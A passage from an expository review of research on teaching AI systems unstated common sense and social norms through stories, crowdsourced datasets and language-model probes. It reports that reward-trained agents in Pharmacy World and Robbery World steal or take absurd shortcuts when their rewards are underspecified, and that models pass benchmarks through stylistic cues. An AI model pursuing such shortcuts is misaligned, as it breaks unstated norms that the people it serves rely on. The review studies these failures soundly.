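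Programs scored close to chance, which is about 50 percent. The best program tested, a neural network trained on ROCStories, chose the right ending 58.5 percent of the time. The event chain method scored 47.8 percent when trained on news and 49.4 percent when trained on ROCStories. It used only verbs and grammatical roles, so it could not distinguish going to a homeless shelter from going to the beach.

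The right ending to a story is not always the more likely one in real life. In one test, Jim runs up a debt of $10,000 on his first credit card and realizes that he was foolish. In the right ending he makes a plan to repay it, and in the wrong one he opens another credit card. Plenty of people in Jim's position open another card. The workers who checked the endings may have been judging what someone who has learned a lesson ought to do, or just how such stories usually end, and the test does not separate either of these from what usually happens in life.

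### Choosing an ending without the story

*The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style* (Schwartz, Sap and colleagues, 2017) showed that a program could do well on Mostafazadeh and colleagues' test without understanding stories at all. A year earlier, Mostafazadeh and colleagues had thought they could safely rule this out. Schwartz, Sap and colleagues trained a simple classifier on features of the endings' style, such as their length and the words and letter sequences they contained. The classifier never saw the four sentences before the ending, yet it chose the right ending about 72 percent of the time. The best program in 2016 had reached only 58.5 percent with the whole story available.

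The style features worked because people write differently when they are deliberately writing a wrong ending, even though the same worker wrote both endings and each made sense on its own. Schwartz and colleagues could also distinguish endings that people wrote for their own stories from those they added to somebody else's. Combining the style features with a language model's predictions gave the best result on the test at that time, about 75 percent.

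The stories were still useful, and so was the idea of testing whether a program knows what comes next. But a score on the original test could no longer count as evidence that a program understood the story or knew the unstated fact, unless researchers showed that it had not relied on style. In 2018, some of the test's designers helped produce a revised version with smaller differences in style between right and wrong endings.

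### Asking for the missing part directly

A program given a collection of stories still has to work out what the writers left out. From 2019, researchers increasingly asked people to write down this missing information.

Maarten Sap and colleagues built ATOMIC (2019) by asking Mechanical Turk workers nine kinds of question about some 24,000 short events, such as "PersonX pays PersonY a compliment". The questions included why X did it, what X needed to do first, and how X and Y would feel or react afterwards. Workers might answer that X wanted to be nice and that Y would feel flattered. The researchers collected about 877,000 answers and found that neural networks trained on some of the events could suggest sensible answers for new ones. Later that year, another group fine-tuned a pretrained language model on the collection to make COMET. Human judges accepted up to 77.5 percent of its first-choice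 answers. Most of the events had no story around them, so the workers had to imagine one. Their answers record what English-speaking people on one website thought likely, and the effects of an event such as a compliment differ from place to place.

GLUCOSE (2020), by Nasrin Mostafazadeh and another team, returned to asking about events within stories. Workers read a story from ROCStories and explained one of its sentences along ten dimensions. Five covered what led to the event or made it possible, such as an earlier event, a feeling, or somebody's location, and five covered its results. Workers wrote each explanation twice, once about the characters in the story and once as a general rule about people and things. If a boy falls off his bike after turning sharply, the rule might be that somebody who turns sharply on a bike may fall off. The collection contains about 670,000 of these statements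 and rules. Existing language models predicted them poorly, but after fine-tuning on the collection, the best model produced explanations of new stories that judges rated close to people's own. The workers again came from Mechanical Turk, and they explained stories that other workers on the site had written. The two groups therefore shared much common ground, and an explanation that seemed obvious to both might not seem so to a reader from elsewhere.

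For Moral Stories (2021), Denis Emelin and colleagues had online workers write 12,000 stories about norms, each seven sentences long. The first sentence states a prescriptive norm, and the next two describe a situation and what somebody in it wants. The story then splits into two branches. In one, the person gets what they want while respecting the norm, and in the other they break it. Each branch ends with a consequence. The workers chose the norms from an earlier collection of rules of thumb that other online workers had written. Language models fine-tuned on the stories became good at identifying which action followed the norm, especially when they were also given the norm and the consequence. They were less good at writing a suitable action, though the results improved when they wrote several drafts and another model chose among them. The models only described what a character should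 do, and the researchers did not test whether a system would do it. Most of the workers lived in the United States, so the norms are largely American, and a model trained on them might misjudge an Indian wedding much as the American readers of the letter did.

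## Agents rewarded for acting as a story describes, 2013 to 2023

A language model trained on Moral Stories can often identify the decent thing to do, but that training doesn't make a system do it. Reinforcement learning shapes behavior directly, because an agent learns to repeat actions that earned it reward. Someone still has to decide what earns reward, and ordinary good conduct is hard to express in numbers. Mark Riedl and his colleagues at Georgia Tech tried to derive the rewards from stories.

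Riedl (2016) writes in *Computational Narrative Intelligence* that humanity would ideally come with a user manual that people could scan into a computer, but he thinks the real world is too complex for anyone to write one. He suggests using a culture's fiction instead, and treating the protagonists as examples of people acting on their culture's values, whether they are eating at a restaurant or saving the world. Stories can also reveal what characters are thinking, which a machine could not see by watching people. One of his examples is the tale of Washington and the cherry tree, which led more children to confess in Kang Lee's experiment. In *Using stories to teach human values to artificial agents* (2016), Riedl and Brent Harrison hypothesize that a machine that can read and understand stories can learn the tacit values of the culture that produced them.

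Riedl also writes that published stories are a poor source for learning ordinary behavior, because every story interesting enough to tell is in some sense an outlier. Because of this reporting bias, a program could read many newspaper reports of bank robberies and never learn what most robberies have in common. He mentions several ways around the problem, including inferring a norm from a story in which someone breaks it, having programs read children's books about the first day of school, and paying people to write down typical cases.

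His group mostly took the last course. The early experiments therefore used plain accounts written for the purpose, not novels or fables, even though the argument is about the world's fiction.

### From requested stories to a plot graph

The group's system for learning from such accounts was Scheherazade, which Li, Lee-Urban and Riedl built to create interactive stories on any topic (*Toward Autonomous Crowd-Powered Creation of Interactive Narratives*, 2012). It needed something like a script for each topic, which the researchers did not want to write by hand. *Crowdsourcing Narrative Intelligence* (Li, Lee-Urban and colleagues, 2012) notes that a simple model of restaurant behavior had taken 87 rules, and a game about a high school prom more than 5,000. The researchers instead paid workers on Mechanical Turk roughly 60 cents a story.

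The workers had to describe typical events in the order they happen, with one activity and one verb per sentence. They also had to use the names they were given instead of pronouns, so that the program never had to work out who "she" was. In one story, John drives to the restaurant, stands in line, orders food, waits for it, sits down and eats. The story is useful because it spells out ordinary steps that people usually leave unsaid. The researchers collected 30 stories about fast food restaurants and 68 about a date at a movie theater.

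Scheherazade turned such a collection into a plot graph, a graph of the events that can occur in a type of situation. It did this in several steps:

1. It grouped sentences that describe the same event, such as "John orders food" and "Mary orders a burger", by comparing their grammar and the meanings of their words. It also compared how far into the story each sentence came, because a couple may wait in line once for tickets and again for popcorn. It discarded sentences that fit no group.
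2. For every pair of events, it counted how many stories put one before the other, and it added an arrow to the graph if the evidence was strong enough.
3. It compared how often two events appear in the same story with how often they would by chance. Events that avoid each other are probably alternatives, such as driving up to the window and sitting down inside.
4. It marked some events as optional, meaning that an acceptable story can do without them.

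The second step used a simple test. If n stories mention both events and k of them put the first one first, then

confidence = [C(n, 1) + C(n, 2) + … + C(n, k)] / 2ⁿ

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i things out of n. Suppose five stories mention both ordering and paying, and four put ordering first. The confidence is (5 + 10 + 10 + 5) / 32, or 0.94, and the program accepts the arrow because this is above a threshold of about 0.7. A second pass restored some rejected arrows if they made the distances between events in the graph more like those in the stories.

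Li and colleagues asked 144 workers to check the order of events in the movie date script. The workers agreed with the script 70 percent of the time when it put one event directly before another, but only 28 percent of the time when it left two events unordered, though they often disagreed with one another about those pairs too. The third and fourth steps were still preliminary in 2012, and the fast food script mixed together the drive-through and the dining room. *Story Generation with Crowdsourced Plot Graphs* (Li, Lee-Urban and colleagues, 2013) presented a system that wrote new stories about topics it had no model of beforehand. In a large evaluation, its stories were about as good as simple ones by untrained people.

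A plot graph can also help a program understand a story that skips steps. Purdy and Riedl's *Reading Between the Lines* used plot graphs for this, much as SAM had used its restaurant script. Their method drew inferences faster than an older one, with no significant loss of accuracy. According to DARPA (2013), the American defense research agency that funded the project, the technique requires people to agree on a situation's main events, though not necessarily on their order.

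### A trip to the pharmacy

Quixote, the group's next system, used a plot graph to reward an agent. Earlier researchers had trained agents on demonstrations, which require a person to act out the whole task in the agent's own world. A storyteller can skip steps and does not need to know anything about that world.

Harrison and Riedl (2016), in *Towards Learning From Stories*, tried the idea in Pharmacy World, a small grid with a house, a bank, a doctor's office, a clinic and a pharmacy. The agent has to bring home medicine. It can buy weak drugs with money from the bank, but the better, strong drugs also require a prescription. To get one, it needs a medical examination, and each attempt fails a quarter of the time. It can also take whatever it needs without asking.

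Georgia Tech's *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents* (2016), a press release named after Riedl and Harrison's paper, describes a robot in the same position. If told to fetch a prescription as fast as possible, the robot would learn to rob the pharmacy. To see why, suppose it gets 100 points for coming home with the drugs and loses 1 for each step. The last column shows what happens if it instead gains 10 points for a step that matches an event in the stories. All the numbers are illustrative.

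| Route | Steps | Story events among them | Total for drugs alone | Total with story rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steal the drugs | 20 | 3 | 80 | 113 |
| Get a prescription and money, then buy them | 35 | 8 | 65 | 153 |

With the first reward, the agent has no reason to visit the bank. It does what its designer asked, which was only to get the medicine in few steps. A person asking someone else to do this would leave out "and pay for it" because both take that for granted.

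Quixote filled this gap in four steps:

1. Harrison and Riedl drew a plot graph with events such as going to the bank, getting a prescription and buying strong drugs. They made it by hand, without using Scheherazade, so that they could test the later steps separately.
2. The program listed all 213 event sequences that the graph allowed and combined them into a tree with 827 nodes. Sequences that start the same way share a branch until they diverge.
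3. Each time the agent moved to the next event on a branch, it earned 10 points multiplied by that event's importance, which is the share of the stories containing it. In every other state it lost 1 point.
4. The agent practiced for 200,000 rounds, acting mostly at random at first and then increasingly choosing what had worked.

The tree records where the agent is in the story. Without it, an agent that earns points for entering the bank could keep walking in and out to earn more.

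The trained agent went to the clinic, then to the bank, then to the pharmacy to buy the strong drugs, and then home. If the clinic's examination failed, it tried the doctor's office after visiting the bank. If that failed too, it bought the weak drugs. The graph allowed all three routes, and none involved theft. The stories did not include each turn on the way to the bank, so the agent found those moves by trial and error.

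In *Learning from Stories*, Harrison, Banerjee and Riedl then showed replays to 83 people and asked which agent acted more like a human. In 108 comparisons with an agent rewarded only for bringing drugs home, viewers chose Quixote 74 times and the other agent 20 times. In 91 comparisons with a replay that followed what a majority of three human players had done, viewers chose Quixote 14 times and the other replay 42 times, and called the two equal in the rest.

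When the clinic did not provide a prescription, the human players kept trying to get one before doing anything else, while Quixote went to the bank because that was more efficient. The graph allowed either order. The difference seems to arise because people prefer to finish one errand before starting the next, a preference that was missing from both the stories and the reward.

### When the payment is missing

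Harrison and colleagues also removed single events from the tree, as if no storyteller had mentioned them or the program had failed to recognize them. Most removals did no harm. But the agent went back to stealing when the missing event was withdrawing money, buying strong drugs or buying weak drugs.

Each of these events has a shortcut. Buying takes a request and a purchase, while stealing takes one action. Without an extra reward for acting honestly, the agent takes the shortcut. When the researchers removed an event with no such shortcut, the agent still had to act decently to reach its goal.

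This failure matters more for stories than the experiment may suggest, because tellers tend to skip steps like paying. Quixote's importance weights make the problem worse. If only 2 percent of stories mentioned payment, the event would earn 0.2 points instead of 10, too little to make a walk to the bank worthwhile. Stories written on request avoid this only if the workers include the obvious steps. The students who described a restaurant visit for Bower and his colleagues still left out dipping the spoon.

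Imperfect matching between words and actions caused the same trouble. In another test, the program compared word embeddings to match story events with the agent's actions. It matched "buy strong drugs" with both purchasing the drugs and picking them up, which is theft if the agent hasn't asked first. The agent stole unless the reward for purchasing was high enough to make up for the extra step. Harrison and colleagues conclude that designers have to tune the reward carefully wherever an unacceptable alternative exists. Designers must already know which alternatives are unacceptable to do that, so this part of the norm against stealing came from the designer rather than the stories.

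### Robbing a bank the expected way

In *Learning From Stories*, Harrison and Riedl (2016) built Robbery World, a simulated bank robbery, and used it with stories written by Mechanical Turk workers. Its characters are a robber called John, a teller called Sally, and the police, with 97 possible actions between them. The scene ends when John leaves with the money or is arrested or killed.

Without stories, the program found two absurd solutions. When it earned a reward for reaching any ending, the police arrived at once and arrested John before he had taken anything. When it earned a reward for John leaving with the money, he walked in, took the money from the cash register and walked out without dealing with anybody, although in every story in the collection he interacts with Sally or the police.

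For the runs guided by stories, Harrison and Riedl counted a result as consistent only if the best sequence of actions matched one of the plots used in training. They planned to match events to actions by hand in one run and by program, at different levels of strictness, in the others. The program discarded any event that matched no action, so stricter matching left fewer distinct plots. There were 2,936 at a similarity threshold of 0.6, 52 at 0.7 and 3 at 0.8. A looser threshold keeps more of the variety in what people wrote but risks more mistakes like the one about buying and picking up.

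In a comment quoted in a GreaterWrong post, Riedl said that Quixote had not learned the lesson "do not steal" but "simply prefers to not steal after reading and emulating the stories it was provided". Of the three outcomes, this is acting on a norm without knowing it. The agent pays for medicine in Pharmacy World but cannot state the norm or apply it to other goods, such as a bicycle.

### Goofus and Gallant

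A collection of typical stories shows what people usually do, but to teach what they ought to do, somebody has to mark some behavior as good and some as bad. The American comic strip *Goofus and Gallant*, which has run in the children's magazine *Highlights* since the 1940s, has clearly marked examples of both in every installment, so the reader always knows which boy to copy. Gallant shares, helps and apologizes, while Goofus does the opposite.

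In 2020 Md Sultan Al Nahian, Spencer Frazier, Riedl and Harrison used the strip to train classifiers, programs that sort descriptions of behavior into normative and non-normative. They did not need anyone to label the examples, because the character's name served as the label. They then tried the classifiers on other kinds of text, including plots from a 1920s handbook for writers and summaries of science fiction, with little or no further training. This is a harder test than new installments of the comic, because these texts include situations that seldom come up in it.

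The following year the team used a classifier of this kind to guide agents in three small text games. Each agent received rewards from the game for completing the task and from the classifier for actions whose descriptions sounded like something Gallant would do. The games included chances to leave the task and help somebody. The team reported that some ways of combining the two rewards produced agents that still completed the task and whose behavior people considered better.

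Quixote needed a plot graph for each situation and had no guidance outside it, whereas a classifier trained on Goofus and Gallant can judge any action that somebody can describe. But the classifier judges only a short description, which may leave out much of what makes an act right or wrong. For example, walking out of a restaurant without paying seems wrong, but it may be less clear if the kitchen is on fire. The comic also draws on one country's idea of a well-behaved child.

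### One story instead of hundreds

*Story Shaping* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2023) uses only one story. Its agents play text games, in which the player reads a description of a place and types a short command. A person writes a story about how to do the task, and the agent earns extra reward whenever the game world comes to resemble the world of the story.

Before training, a program turns the story into a graph of relations with three parts each. "I drink coffee in the kitchen", for example, yields the relations (you, drink, coffee) and (you, in, kitchen). While playing, the agent builds a second graph of its own world by answering questions such as "Where am I?" and "What am I carrying?" At each step its reward is

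r′ = r + α r_s + β r_e

Here r is the game's own score. The story reward r_s is a fixed amount for each relation that the agent has just added to its graph and that also appears in the story's graph. The exploration reward r_e grows with the number of relations the agent has not met before, and α and β weight the two extra rewards.

In the game *9:05*, by Adam Cadre, a man wakes up to a ringing phone and has to go to work. Peng and colleagues gave the agent a one-sentence story whose narrator gets up, has a Pop-Tart for breakfast, showers and then starts work. Suppose that getting to work scores 5, that each match with the story adds 1, and that each new relation adds 0.1. An agent that leaves at once and finds 3 new relations gets 5.3. One that first eats the Pop-Tart and showers has 2 matches and perhaps 9 new relations, which makes 7.9. (These numbers are illustrative and ignore the discount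 that makes later rewards count for less.)

The story doesn't specify where the bathroom is or how to get to the kitchen, so the agent has to find out by exploring. The graph also omits the order of events by design, so if the game requires an order, the agent learns it by trial and error.

A story can mention things that the game lacks. In one that ChatGPT wrote, the man showers, gets dressed, checks his wallet and keys, and perhaps has a cup of coffee before work, but there is no coffee in *9:05*. The agent never earns the reward for that relation, but it loses nothing and still earns rewards for the parts of the story it can carry out. Quixote's tree was more brittle, since a missing event could lead the agent to steal.

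People who play the original game usually assume the morning is an ordinary one too, and the game relies on that assumption. The man turns out to be a burglar who has killed the owner of the house and slept in the owner's bed.

### Three experiments

The first experiment compared an existing agent for text games, Q\*BERT, with and without Story Shaping. Besides *9:05*, the games were Shopping, in which the player buys clothes, and See Doctor, in which a sick player needs medicine. Both versions won equally often, in 95 to 100 percent of 20 runs per game. The score in the table measures commonsense behavior.

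| Game | Steps with story | Steps without | Score with story | Score without | Highest possible score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *9:05* | 16.30 | 7.25 | 3.90 | 0.40 | 4 |
| Shopping | 12.35 | 6.30 | 3.70 | 0.90 | 4 |
| See Doctor | 19.15 | 14.30 | 6.70 | 0.70 | 8 |

The differences are large, but the scores show only that the agent did what its story described, not that it worked out anything the story left unsaid. In *9:05*, the agent scored 2 points for using the shower and 2 for eating the Pop-Tart, the two things its story names. The other games awarded points in the same way, such as for using the coupon that the shopping story mentions.

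Human judges are a better check. Thirty people, at least ten per game, read transcripts of both agents and chose the one that showed more common sense. They favored the agent with the story, clearly for *9:05* and Shopping and less clearly for See Doctor. They did not find its actions easier to understand, and some preferred the baseline because its transcripts were shorter.

For the second experiment, the researchers built a fantasy town on LIGHT, a game platform, and wrote stories for a thief, an adventurer, a thug and a bum. They trained KG-A2C, another existing agent, separately on each character's story, and all the resulting agents had to reach the same meadow. A further 29 people saw two agents trained on different characters' stories and had to say which was which. Depending on the character, 58 to 73 percent got it right, 12 to 24 percent got it wrong, and the rest could not tell.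 One story was enough to give an agent a recognizable way of doing things, although each story named most of the objects that made the character identifiable.

In the third experiment, ChatGPT wrote the stories, and 34 people judged the results against a baseline without a story. The table shows their choices beside those from the first experiment.

| Game or character | Who wrote the story | Chose agent with story | Chose baseline | Saw no difference |
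|---|---|---|---|---|
| *9:05* | Human | 64% | 9% | 27% |
| Shopping | Human | 67% | 8% | 25% |
| See Doctor | Human | 54% | 23% | 23% |
| *9:05* | ChatGPT | 71% | 14% | 14% |
| Shopping | ChatGPT | 63% | 25% | 13% |
| Thief | ChatGPT | 57% | 29% | 14% |
| Adventurer | ChatGPT | 83% | 17% | 0% |

The results for See Doctor and the thief were not statistically significant. Peng and colleagues also report a result for the thug, although they say in their appendix that ChatGPT would not write about violence and that they left the thug out. ChatGPT did write a story for the bum, so the result labeled as the thug's may be the bum's.

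Peng and colleagues present this as a test of stories whose writer does not know the agent's world. That is mostly true of *9:05*, where ChatGPT was given only a description of the first room. For the fantasy town, however, their prompt listed the places and the objects in them, including the rabbits in the manor house. The stories about the thief and the adventurer therefore provide little evidence of how well the method works when the writer does not know the world.

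### Where the missing content came from

Peng and colleagues describe stories as a way to pass on tacit knowledge, citing the army research by Hedlund and colleagues. But most of what their agent got from its story was stated in the text. A person who reads about the shower and the Pop-Tart knows that showers make people clean, that breakfast relieves hunger, and that colleagues would notice if somebody skipped the shower. The agent eats because eating earns it a reward, and its graph contains the relation (I, eat, Pop-Tart), which Peng and colleagues call a placeholder for the effects of eating when these are not otherwise known.

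The rest came from other sources. The agent learned the route and the order by trial and error, as in Pharmacy World. Pretrained language models parsed the story and answered the questions about the agent's surroundings, so some knowledge of language and everyday objects came from their training text. The researchers supplied the command templates, and the games already included the showers and coupons.

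An ablation could measure these contributions. For instance, researchers could give the agent a list of objects ("Pop-Tart, shower") instead of a story and see whether human judges notice a difference. Such a list might do nearly as well, because the agent ignores the order of events and uses only relations between people, actions and things. If so, the story would be a convenient way to write down a list of rewards, which is still useful for people who can't program.

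Story Shaping is also limited as a way to teach norms, because it rewards the agent for matching the story but doesn't punish it for breaking a norm. If the agent were told a story like Maya's with a happier ending, in which she eats her soup and goes home with no mention of payment, it would earn points for the soup but none for paying. It would pay only if the game forced it to. In Shopping, both the agent with a story and the baseline gave money to the staff before taking the clothes, so this result doesn't show that the story taught the agent to pay.

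### Bad protagonists, typical behavior and small worlds

Rewarding an agent for acting as a story describes includes no check on whether the story is worth copying, and protagonists often behave badly. Georgia Tech's press release says that Quixote earns reward for acting like a story's protagonist instead of randomly or like the antagonist, but in Robbery World the protagonist robs a bank. In a story used by Peng and colleagues, a thug kills a watchmaker who cheated him, and their agent learned to play the thug as reliably as other agents learned to eat breakfast.

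Riedl's answer is about fiction as a whole, where he expects protagonists to live mostly by their culture's values. That may be true, but no experiment with these agents tested it, because the researchers chose or requested every story. A commenter on the GreaterWrong post suggested raising machines like children, starting with fairy tales that keep good and evil apart and introducing stories that break moral rules only later. *Goofus and Gallant* resembles the first half of that plan. In either case, someone who already knows the norms has to sort the stories.

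A related objection applies even when a story's characters behave well. A plot graph records descriptive norms (what people do) but not prescriptive ones (what they should do), so an agent that learned from honest accounts of driving on an empty highway might earn points for speeding. Quixote would also assign more value to events that people mentioned more often, whether or not they approved of them.

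One defense of the method is that typical behavior is at least a reasonable starting point for an agent that has to fit in among people. Most pharmacy customers pay, and a robot that behaved like them would cause less trouble than one that only tried to finish in the fewest steps. Riedl expects agents that follow social values to avoid harming or inconveniencing people whenever possible. This defense works where custom and morality agree, as they do in the setting the researchers picked for their main test.

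The worlds were also tiny. Pharmacy World has five buildings, and Robbery World has 97 actions, only one of which can happen at a time. In Quixote, the agent's problem grows with the tree, and a single robbery scene could produce 6,047 nodes. Georgia Tech's press release describes the technique as a primitive first step toward general moral reasoning, best suited to robots with a limited purpose. Dreyfus's objection to scripts also applies, since a plot graph for pharmacies does not help an agent notice that its errand has turned into something else, such as a medical emergency in the line. Quixote lets the agent depart from the stories when that is a more efficient way to reach its goal, but stealing was attractive because it was efficient.

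More stories could cover more situations, and by 2023 they no longer had to cost 60 cents each. Peng and colleagues got their stories by asking ChatGPT what a person would do before going to work. The answers included brushing teeth, getting dressed and picking up the keys, steps that the writers of ChatGPT's training text mostly had no reason to record.

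## What language models recover from text that leaves it out, 2020 to 2026

ChatGPT could describe a morning routine because it was trained mostly to predict text. In 2020, researchers disagreed about whether such training could teach a model what writers leave out.

### Two predictions

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) make the best-known argument that a language model cannot learn meaning from text alone. They call the observable side of language, such as marks on a page or letters in a file, its form. They define meaning as the relation between a form and something outside language, above all what the speaker wants to get across, so understanding a sentence means working back from its form to that intention. Because a language model trains only on form, half of the relation never appears in its training data, and they conclude that it cannot learn the relation, however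 much text it gets.

In their thought experiment, two people called A and B live on separate islands and type messages to each other through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at finding patterns, and it eventually learns to predict B's replies well enough to cut the cable and take B's place. A may not notice while she only wants to chat about her day. Then she sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks. The octopus doesn't know what a rope or a coconut is, so it replies "Cool idea, great job!", as B often did. When a bear chases A and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus can't give her a useful answer.

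Bender and Koller asked GPT-2, a language model from 2019, the bear question and got the reply "You're not going to get away with this!" Today's chatbots give much better advice, but this is weaker evidence against the argument than it seems, because people have written a lot about bears, and Bender and Koller accept that a system can do well where new messages resemble old ones. They also exempt systems that learn from more than form, such as those trained on photographs or on examples that people have labeled, and developers now commonly use both.

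The octopus eavesdropping on A and B's cable also hears mostly what one of them did not already know, a problem that Bender and Koller do not dwell on. For example, A and B both know that coconuts are hard, so they have no reason to say so.

The training task gives a reason to expect the opposite. Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues point out in *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) that knowing what usually happens makes it easier to predict the next word. A person who reads "Donna used the shampoo to wash her filthy" expects "hair" and not "car". A model could get better at prediction by acquiring the same knowledge. For example, it would better predict the word after "she left the restaurant without" if it internally represented the fact that diners pay, even if no text in its training data states this. Kauf and colleagues also give reasons for doubt. There are far more combinations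 of people, actions and objects than any collection of text contains, and reporting bias affects which ones writers mention.

Researchers can test whether a model favors what is true but seldom stated over what is unusual but often stated. This is a narrower question than whether the model understands in Bender and Koller's sense, which no test made of words could settle.

### Rare deaths and green bananas

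The models did poorly in the first tests. In *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, Shwartz and Choi (2020) revisited Gordon and Van Durme's comparison of phrase counts for murdering and breathing. They used American statistics to estimate how often events from blinking to dying happen in a person's lifetime. They compared these estimates with phrase counts from the web and with the scores that three models gave to verbs in sentences such as "The person is ___".

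Shwartz and Choi measured the mismatch with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. The phrase counts had a divergence of 2.94 from real life. RoBERTa, the best of the models, had 3.08, and BERT and GPT-2 both had 3.77. The models gave some score to every action, including those missing from the phrase counts. They were closer to reality than the counts on blinking and eating but further from it on thinking and breathing, and they exaggerated dying even more. BERT's top two completions of "The person is" were "killed" and "married". Shwartz and Choi suspect the cause is Wikipedia, which was part of BERT's training text and has many articles about dead people. Obituaries had similarly distorted Chambers and Jurafsky's event chain about employment.

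However, these scores are hard to interpret. Writers rarely continue "The person is" with "breathing", so a model that predicts writing well should give the word a low score there even if it has learned that everybody breathes. Shwartz and Choi acknowledge that the scores are not frequencies, although researchers often treat them as a measure of plausibility.

Shwartz and Choi also had models describe what happens after an ordinary event. Given a man turning on a faucet, one model wrote that the water started running in a steady stream, while a version of GPT-2 wrote that his blood was sprayed everywhere. On a test of choosing the likelier of two causes or effects, the best model was right 61 percent of the time, against 55 percent for always giving the more common answer. They then tried using failed expectations, which Gordon and Van Durme had recommended as a source of unstated facts.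 This usually made the results worse, because the word "not" had too little effect on the scores. For example, a model rated it plausible that a cook had run out of onions and yet his eyes did not water.

Models did well on some early tests. Van Durme and colleagues reported in *Probing Neural Language Models for Human Tacit Assumptions* that models were very good at naming a concept from the properties people associate with it.

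Colors allow a cleaner test, since most people agree about the color of a banana and few bother to write it down. In Google's collection of digitized books, "green banana" is more than four times as common as "yellow banana". For *The World of an Octopus*, Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) asked online workers how often each of 521 objects comes in each of 11 colors. For 198 of the objects, such as carrots and spinach, one color dominated. Writers put a color word before these objects about 6% of the time, compared with 20% for things like shirts and cars that can be any color, as Grice's maxim of quantity would predict. Language models' guesses about colors matched the books more closely than the workers' answers, and Paik and colleagues concluded that reporting bias inherently limits training on text alone.

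That conclusion held for about a year, until *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) tested much larger models on the same objects. A model's size is its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. The table shows how often each method named the usual color of the single-color objects.

| Method | Parameters | Correct |
|---|---|---|
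| Counting phrases in Google's books | None | 43.9% |
| RoBERTa | 335 million | 42.9% |
| GPT-2 | 1.5 billion | 40.4% |
| GPT-3, smallest version | 350 million | 19.7% |
| GPT-3, middle version | 6.7 billion | 53.5% |
| GPT-3, largest version | 175 billion | 82.3% |
| PaLM, smallest version | 8 billion | 53.0% |
| PaLM, largest version | 540 billion | 80.8% |

The largest models' rankings of colors also agreed more with people than with the books. Liu and colleagues reviewed ten of PaLM's errors and found only one answer that was clearly wrong, a red picnic basket.

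The GPT-3 and PaLM figures come from prompts that included five worked examples. Without them, the largest PaLM model scored only 53.0 percent. Examples about other objects give a model little information about bananas, but they make clear that the question is about typical colors. PaLM had apparently learned many colors that it gave only when the prompt made this clear. Some of the failures of 2020 may also have come from unclear prompts.

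Liu and colleagues caution that the phrase counts cover only two or three words at a time, so a longer passage in the training text may have said outright that bananas are yellow. The models may also have learned that writers seldom use "most" with an unusual color. A large model recovered a fact that simple counting got wrong, but nobody showed that it inferred the fact from text that never stated it.

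### Impossible events and unlikely ones

Kauf and colleagues tested models' knowledge of events with pairs of sentences that differed only slightly, such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher". A model passed if it gave the sensible sentence a higher probability. The later version of their paper covers five models, from BERT (2018) to MPT (2023).

| Odd sentence in the pair | Kind of event | People correct | Models correct, on average |
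|---|---|---|---|
| The laptop bought the teacher | Impossible | 100% | 96% |
| The actor won the battle (instead of the award) | Unusual | 99% | 89% |
| The criminal arrested the cop | Unlikely | 100% | 85% |
| The boy tutored the nanny | Unlikely | 95% | 78% |

Hardly anyone writes down that laptops cannot buy people, yet the models did best on this kind of knowledge. This result counts against the strongest version of Gordon and Van Durme's fifth hypothesis, that some knowledge is too basic to appear in text. Such knowledge does leave a pattern in text, since the subject of "bought" is nearly always a person or a company.

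The models had more trouble with unlikely events than with impossible ones, and reporting bias may be part of the reason. A local paper might report on a boy who tutors his nanny, but it won't report on the thousands of nannies who tutor boys. Text therefore contains a distorted sample of unlikely events and almost no impossible ones, except in fantasy and jokes. Most norms concern events that are possible but unlikely, such as leaving a restaurant without paying.

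Larger models did better on the nanny sentences, and MPT, with 30 billion parameters, reached 84 percent. But the probabilities depended heavily on which words a sentence contained. If a model gave one sentence of a pair a high probability, it usually gave the reversed sentence a high probability too, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.95. People's ratings did not show this pattern. The models did well when a sentence changed from active to passive, but less well when synonyms replaced its words.

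### High scores on commonsense tests

Models released since then do so well on the standard commonsense tests that the scores are no longer very informative. In HellaSwag, a 2019 test that is one of the most widely used, the system reads the start of a short description and chooses the sensible continuation from four options. When the test came out, people scored above 95 percent and the best model scored below 50. In March 2023 OpenAI reported 95.3 percent for GPT-4.

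In *What the HellaSwag?* (2025), Pavel Chizhov and colleagues reported that the HellaSwag test contains ungrammatical questions, typing errors, and items with more than one good answer. When they removed the question or replaced it with meaningless Latin filler, more than 65 percent of the models' choices stayed the same. Schwartz and colleagues had found the same weakness in the Story Cloze Test in 2017.

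A high score on such a test no longer distinguishes strong models from each other. A model can also score well without working out what would happen next, either by recognizing which ending looks like normal writing or because its training text included the test. The test also supplies a cue along with the question, as the topic did for Bransford and Johnson's laundry passage, so a model may choose correctly when asked about a missing step but fail to include that step unprompted.

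### Captions that say too little

The strongest recent evidence that more data does not solve the problem comes from a study of vision-language models, which handle images and text together and learn largely from captions. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) argues that caption writers follow Grice's maxims. Someone who posts a photo of a cat and a dog writes "a cat and a dog", because "a cat left of a dog" would suggest that the position matters. Caption writers don't count the cats in a picture if "a group of cats" will do, or mention that there are no parrots. A caption for a photo of a boy throwing a ball doesn't say that the ball will fall.

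Kamath and colleagues estimated how often captions express spatial relations, counts, negations, and what comes before or after. They searched for words such as "under" and "left of", then checked 100 matches of each kind by hand, because some matches, such as "jeans under $25", don't describe position. In LAION, a collection of about two billion web captions, an estimated 0.1 percent of captions expressed a spatial relation, while 3.2 percent contained the word "black".

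They then tested models trained on captions of this kind. CLIP models, trained on LAION, learn to match pictures with captions. Molmo produces text about a picture, and the people who wrote its training captions were told to mention counts and positions. The task in each test is to give the right caption or number for a picture, and people get essentially everything right.

| Kind of information | Share of LAION | Score of a large CLIP model | Share of Molmo's training text | Score of the best Molmo model | Score from guessing |
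|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 0.1% | 26.0 | 2.2% | 87.6 | 25.0 |
| Counting | 1.7% | 60.0 | 16.8% | 83.8 | 11.1 |
| Negation | 0.1% | 13.2 | 3.2% | 41.3 | 25.0 |
| Before and after | 0.2% | 59.0 | 0.3% | 80.5 | 50.0 |

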